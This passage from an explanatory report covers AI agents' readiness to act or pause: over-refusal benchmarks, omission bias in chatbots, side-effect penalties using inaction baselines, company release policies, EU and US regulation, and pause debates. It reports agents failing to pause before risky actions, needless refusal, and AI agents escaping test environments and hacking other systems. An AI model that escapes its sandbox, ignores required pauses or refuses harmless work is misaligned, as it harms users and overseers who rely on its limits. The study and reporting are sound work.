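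The checkpoint did better, but the test favoured it because the researchers had told the software what each tool required. That is manageable for a few tools but a lot of work for hundreds. There were also only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. Between two and six of them still failed with the checkpoint, depending on the model.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame agents' readiness to act partly on how developers score them. In some tests of web agents, an agent that abstains scores zero, the same as one that leaks a user's credit card details. This is a flaw, but bad scoring can also reward doing nothing. They cite a finding that an agent giving only empty responses scored 38% on a well-known test, more than GPT-4o.

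Other researchers have studied needless refusal in chatbots. A test called XSTest uses safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). On OR-Bench, a much larger collection, models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. Both tests also include harmful requests, so a model that agreed to everything would do badly on those. But they assess only single replies, whereas an agent may discover a reason to stop only after it has started work, as in some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used.

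### Do language models prefer to do nothing?

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) investigated whether language models share the omission bias found in people. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation to 285 people in the United States and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The pattern held in a second study with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

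The cooperation problems gave clearer figures than the dilemmas. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. On the Reddit scenarios, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite wordings of the same question. The gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

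Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and only the one tuned to be a good chatbot showed both biases. The base version, trained only to predict text, showed neither, and nor did a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training in particular rather than from the text the models learned from, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

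Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 218 scenarios in *OMIT the Action*. In one, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend is ready to kill it painlessly. Half of the questions ask whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead, and the other half ask whether the driver should stop a friend who is about to do it anyway. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so it cannot be basing its answers on the outcome.

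Across eight models, the share of scenarios with this double "no" ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The larger model had a lower share in all three families where Lee and colleagues compared sizes, with a drop from 49% to 11% for Llama 3.1. Gemini was also inconsistent in another 23% of scenarios, where it chose to intervene both times. The double-"no" rates overstate how common the bias is in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which different moral theories disagreed. Those scenarios produced an average rate of 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample from the full set.

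This test has a more basic problem. Doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model with a habit of saying "no" would look biased towards inaction even if it had no such preference. Huang (2026) gives good reason to worry about this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which put 20 dilemmas to ten newer models 1.35 million times in all, varying the wording and the order and labels of the options. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna had hardly any bias towards either word, but a bias of 0.42 towards giving an affirmative verdict.

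Huang's results suggest that someone who wants an agent's advice on whether to intervene should probably ask what it would do and why, not a yes-or-no question. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, two other models that classified the answers agreed 99.3% of the time. Huang did not test omission bias, so his results do not show how much of it is an effect of wording.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) reports that models are quick to interrupt people, which suggests that they do not have a general preference for inaction. When models monitored a student's work, they stepped in 94% of the time, typically about a quarter of the way through. People in the same role stepped in 74% of the time, about three-quarters of the way through. With the full context, the models became more selective and waited longer, while people hardly changed.

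Chatbots that lean towards inaction in a moral dilemma may therefore be too eager to act when given a task. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested were also better at going ahead than at holding back. Making all models bolder to correct for omission bias could easily make these agents worse.

### Inaction as a yardstick for harm

Designers also use inaction to measure the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed subtracting a penalty if the robot's actions put situations out of reach that would have stayed within reach if it had done nothing. What would have happened without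 the robot's actions is called the *inaction baseline*.

This works well for the vase. If the robot had stood still, the vase would be intact, so the robot is penalised for breaking it and can avoid the penalty by taking a short detour. Comparing the room with how it looked at the start would also protect the vase, but it would give the robot a reason to stop someone eating their lunch, because the lunch was there at the start. With the inaction baseline, the robot is not penalised for changes that other people would have made anyway.

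The baseline can cause problems if it is always what would have happened had the robot never acted. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the robot may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to restore that outcome. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by using a baseline that is updated at every step to what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back counts as damage.

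Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli use the same step-by-step comparison in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), but measure something else. They give the agent a set of other goals and ask how well it could still pursue each of them:

penalty for an action = sum over the goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, which discourages an agent from both breaking things and gathering power it does not need for its task.

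An agent driving a car towards a bend at speed will crash if it does nothing, because doing nothing means not steering. In this example, the agent has one other goal, worth 10 to it if the car is intact, 7 if the car has scraped a parked vehicle and 0 after a crash.

| Action | Value afterwards | Penalty if gains and losses count | Penalty if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and crash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
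| Steer, but scrape a parked vehicle | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Steer round the bend safely | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If gains count as well as losses, as in Turner and colleagues' formula, steering safely brings the largest penalty and crashing brings none. If only losses count, which is closer to Krakovna and colleagues' approach, the agent may steer, but it has no reason to avoid the parked vehicle, because any other outcome looks harmless compared with a crash.

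Both problems come from using a crash as the baseline for measuring harm. A designer can replace "do nothing" with a fallback such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside. If that leaves the car intact, with a value of 10, steering safely brings no penalty and scraping the parked vehicle brings a penalty of 3 under either method. But somebody has to know in advance which fallback is safe, and pulling over can be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to do so.

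Both groups tested their methods in small grid worlds, where doing nothing is easy to define. It can be harder to define for an office agent. An agent that has not yet opened a file can safely leave it alone, as the robot can leave the vase. But an agent halfway through moving customer records between two servers is more like the car, since stopping could leave neither server with a complete set.

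### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It treats excessive caution as a risk just as real as causing harm, and tells Claude that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is justified. OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec, addresses this risk mainly by limiting refusals to specified grounds and telling the model to assume that users have good intentions.

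Anthropic warns that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to find a way to ask someone its question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. This closely fits the extended version of Chow's rule. An ignored question does less harm if the agent keeps working, an error does less harm if the choice can be reversed, and an agent needs more confidence before it takes a destructive action.

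If an AI agent that cannot approve an action passes on an approval for it, Anthropic wants Claude to treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, and to check that report if the action matters. An agent therefore cannot gain permission by passing a request along a chain of other agents.

The constitution includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to create biological weapons. Anthropic notes that Claude can always obey the whole list by refusing, but that refusing is not automatically safe in other ways.

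OpenAI added more detailed guidance for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. Under this guidance, before an agent works with much independence, it and the user should agree on which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The agreement must also include a shutdown timer or something similar, so that the work winds down unless the user renews it.

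The two companies therefore emphasise different defaults for a silent user. Anthropic advises continuing with whatever is useful and reversible, while OpenAI's timer eventually ends the work. These defaults are compatible, since an agent could do reversible work until the timer runs out, and Anthropic also tells Claude that it may close a task in an orderly way if nobody seems to know it is still running. The timer's advantage is that it does not depend on the agent noticing the silence. Its weakness is that winding down also takes work, and an agent moving customer records might need to finish the move before it can safely stop.

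Neither company quantifies the harm from delay or error, so the model has to estimate it, and good guidance does not ensure good estimates. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a few weeks after the constitution, was given no added instructions to be careful. It completed only seven of the 24 tasks the user had authorised and failed to pause in 46 of the 120 where it should have paused.

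## Who can permit or halt advanced AI

The companies that write these instructions also decide whether to build the next model. In the United States and the European Union, a developer needs no licence to train an advanced general-purpose model, use it internally or release it, so the work can continue if the government never decides. What happens if the company never decides depends on the stage.

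| Stage | If the company never decides | If the government never decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training does not start | The company may start training |
| Internal use | Staff do not get the model | The company may use the model |
| Release | The public does not get the model | The company may release the model |
| Withdrawal | The model stays on sale | The model stays on sale |

Somebody at the company must act to release a new model, so indecision there delays the release. After release, indecision on either side keeps the model on sale. Withdrawing the model may achieve little if the company has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who downloaded them can keep using it.

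Where a developer needs permission, a regulator's silence usually blocks a release. Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Without registration, a company cannot launch the chatbot, but it may keep training the model and using it internally. In the United States, a company can release a general chatbot without permission, while software that diagnoses disease from scans generally needs clearance from the FDA. Unusually, the EU treats a public test of high-risk AI as approved if the regulator does not respond within 30 days.

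### The companies' own rules

The leading American developers have each written rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. After approving the report, the two share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

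The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report only if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. When their approval is required, silence from either body withholds it. The policy sets no deadline for an answer and names nobody to decide in their place. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision may need approval, is also responsible for interpreting the policy and so can judge whether approval is needed.

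Some oversight of internal use happens only after that use has begun. If Anthropic finds that a model it is already using internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on a review that takes place before internal use. When Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers, they have 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for their comments before releasing a model.

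The policy's most important change is that Anthropic no longer has to wait by default when safeguards are not ready. Until February 2026, it had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped the promise because a developer that stops alone might let those with the weakest protections set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is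 in. A lack of evidence does not trigger a delay, though the company can still choose to pause.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, calls the threshold for a highly capable model very high. It also points out that the Risk Reports let Anthropic announce that the industry's risks are unacceptable even if the company decides to proceed. Such an announcement would be useful to a government with the power to respond, but it would not stop anything by itself.

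At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets them decide without the group and says the group cannot "filibuster". A release they approve goes ahead unless the board reverses the decision or its safety committee halts the release. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has been able to do this even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

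Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, restricts the general release of its riskiest models, those that reach a "critical capability level". An internal governance body must first find the model's safety case adequate. Silence should therefore block the release, although the framework does not specify which of Google's internal bodies must decide.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can stop them | If that body is silent |
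|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | No approval in that case; otherwise the decision stands |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Board and its safety committee | The decision stands |
| Google DeepMind | Management, with an internal governance body | The governance body, for models at a critical level | No general release at that level |

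All these arrangements are internal, and each company can rewrite its own. OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A single careless developer could therefore give both OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to be less strict.

### What the European Commission can stop

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But these powers have no effect on a model unless the Commission decides to use them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes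 a set amount of computing, but can release the model without waiting for a reply.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were also due to apply in August 2026. European standards bodies were supposed to write the technical standards by 2025 but did not finish in time. This delay led the EU to postpone most of the duties in its July 2026 amendments, until December 2027 in general and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

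Enforcing the original date could have kept some lawful products off the market. Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, but a provider of facial recognition needs a certificate from an outside body if it cannot rely on agreed standards. No standards and few certifiers were ready. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

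The first big test of the Commission's powers may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

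The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". It defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into a stranger's computer does not fit that definition well, even though it happens in the real world.

The companies have a reasonable argument if the agents were running on unreleased models, but a much weaker one if the models were already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only work before release. Providers of the most capable models must also manage serious risks and report serious incidents. If the companies win the argument for unreleased models, the Commission will have little say over a model in the months before release, when its developer knows least about it. National laws against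 hacking would still apply, but they generally require intent.

### American promises and bills

The main federal arrangement in the United States is voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

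These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but missing one is not illegal. An auditor can warn a company about a dangerous model, but the company decides whether to stop.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

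Officials may also have less formal ways to stop a model. The blogger Jeroen Vonk mentions in passing that the US government had Anthropic's Fable 5 pulled in June (Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*). This is thin evidence, and it does not establish what power officials used. By September, Vonk was writing with the next version, Fable 5.1.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would reverse the federal default for the most powerful models. Developers could not deploy one without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, so a slow programme might hold up a release. Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so opponents do not need to vote it down.

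### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also failed to agree on limits on their own use of AI, including in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

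*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some details are second-hand because part of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the text were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the majority offered to negotiate "an instrument", with no commitment that it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected even to "negotiate", and by 3:30 the word had been changed to "elaborate". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed.

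Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Either way, a diplomat who lacks the authority to agree can still block everyone else under a consensus rule.

A group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate defers the decision to a set date, which is better than deferring it indefinitely. But a binding protocol will also need consensus, so the governments that objected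 this year can object again in 2028.

Until then, countries can develop these weapons under the existing laws of war. Russia maintains that those laws are sufficient, and the United States prefers voluntary norms, so neither has much reason to end the deadlock. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* suggests turning to the UN General Assembly, which is more flexible. Governments went outside the Convention to negotiate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, the United States and China joined neither, so a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might bind mainly the countries that already wanted one.

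Chatham House, a British think tank, expects binding global rules on AI to remain nearly impossible until a crisis weakens the vetoes. Its examples are the Chernobyl disaster, which led to new rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that crises do not reliably produce good rules. The examples are persuasive evidence that governments often wait for a crisis, but a crisis is not always necessary. In 1995 the members of this Convention agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. However, no major power was relying on those weapons, whereas several are now investing heavily in autonomous ones.

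### The dispute over a pause

Disagreement about slowing AI now extends to the companies themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. But he wants companies to slow down enough to make it safe. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give evaluators access similar to that of employees. The laws would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace development at the frontier. Bloomberg reported that he wants the US government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026).

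Anthropic has also slowed its own work, delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security (Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading proves little, but it does not suggest that investors will punish every delay.

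In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Dario Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's case against a general pause depends partly on that belief. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that safe AI was impossible, but leaves that judgement to the company.

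#### Lives lost while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against a long delay in building AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century if nothing changes. If such AI could keep people as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect about 1,400 more years of life instead of about 40. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is 42.

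That calculation compares building the AI with never building it, whereas a pause only delays it. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% when companies go ahead now, a person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving to benefit. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If a one-year pause cuts the risk to 19%, the chance becomes 0.9925 × 0.81, or 80.4%, and the pause is worthwhile. If nobody uses the year to make AI safer, the risk stays at 20% and the chance falls to 79.4%.

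The result therefore depends heavily on what people do during the pause, as option value did in the bypass example. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with more elaborate models. He finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's approach leaves out future generations. If they count, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives. The figure of 1,400 years is also a guess about medicine that nobody has developed. His argument still shows that a pause would do harm, much of it to people who are old or ill now.

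#### Who agreed to the risk?

Opponents of the current pace argue that nobody gave the companies permission to take such risks. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

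The moral argument is strong, because a developer that thinks its product might kill everyone seems to be exposing people to a new risk, and on Unruh's view this gives a harm extra weight. A company can reply that its competitors would create the same risk anyway, which is the reasoning behind marginal risk analysis. But if all five companies say this, each can disclaim a risk that they are creating together. The non-profits partly avoid this problem by suing all five, because no company could use the other four as an excuse if an order covered them all, though developers in China and elsewhere could still carry on.

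It is less certain as a legal argument. The law generally allows what it does not forbid, and a judge may think legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must also show they lost money or property because of the practice. Development will continue during the case unless the court grants an interim order halting it.

Neither those who would permit advanced AI nor those who would halt it can point to a public vote for the outcome they prefer. Legislators have not chosen either to accept the risk of catastrophe or to let people die of diseases that AI might cure. In practice, the two positions differ in what happens if nobody makes a further decision.

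| Arrangement | What happens if nobody decides | Who bears the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Development continues | Everyone exposed to a possible catastrophe |
| Pause until a fixed date | Development resumes, whether or not it is safer | The same people, after a delay |
| Pause until certain conditions are met | The pause continues | People who would have benefited from AI |

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised a public statement calling for the last arrangement, a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Those conditions are sensible, but the statement does not specify who would decide that they had been met. If nobody had that authority, the ban could outlast the reasons for it. A fixed end date avoids this problem but lets development resume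 even if the safety work has failed.

### Do more overseers make it harder to stop?

Many of these proposals would add auditors, evaluators or committees. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that these can leave an organisation with less control over its AI because responsibility spreads across departments, some committees exist mainly for show, and outside suppliers control the systems. A fourth mechanism is "authority paralysis", in which people have oversight roles but no clear power to decide. Fear of liability and overlapping duties then delay action. Where this happens, Frimpong expects slow escalation, too many layers of approval and bottlenecks during incidents.

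Whether adding an overseer slows a shutdown depends on how many overseers must agree to it. Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of recognising that a model is dangerous. If all five must agree to halt it, the chance of a halt is 0.6⁵, or 8%. If any one of them can halt it, the chance is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Letting any one reviewer halt a model will also cause more unnecessary halts, and reviewers may hold back if each expects another to act. Frimpong's advice to concentrate veto power and make escalation routes clear fits this reasoning.

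It also matters what the extra layer delays. A committee that delays a company's release by a month may be doing its job, but it is dangerous if staff must wait for its monthly meeting before they can shut down a model that is attacking other computers. Frimpong's proposition is about the speed and coherence of intervention, so evidence of slower releases would not confirm it.

There is no direct evidence for the silence problem yet. Frimpong draws on earlier research into bureaucracies and accidents, describes the propositions as exploratory and does not test them. They mainly concern banks, hospitals, insurers and public bodies, which often buy AI from others. A company that builds its own model has more technical control, so the effect could be smaller there.

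A researcher could test the idea by measuring the time from the first warning to a shutdown in organisations with different numbers of approvers. This comparison might mislead, because organisations with the most dangerous systems probably have more overseers and harder incidents. Following the same organisations before and after a rule change would be better. The auditors and internal controls due under the White House accord could allow such a study, but only if the companies record when staff raised an alarm and who could act on it.
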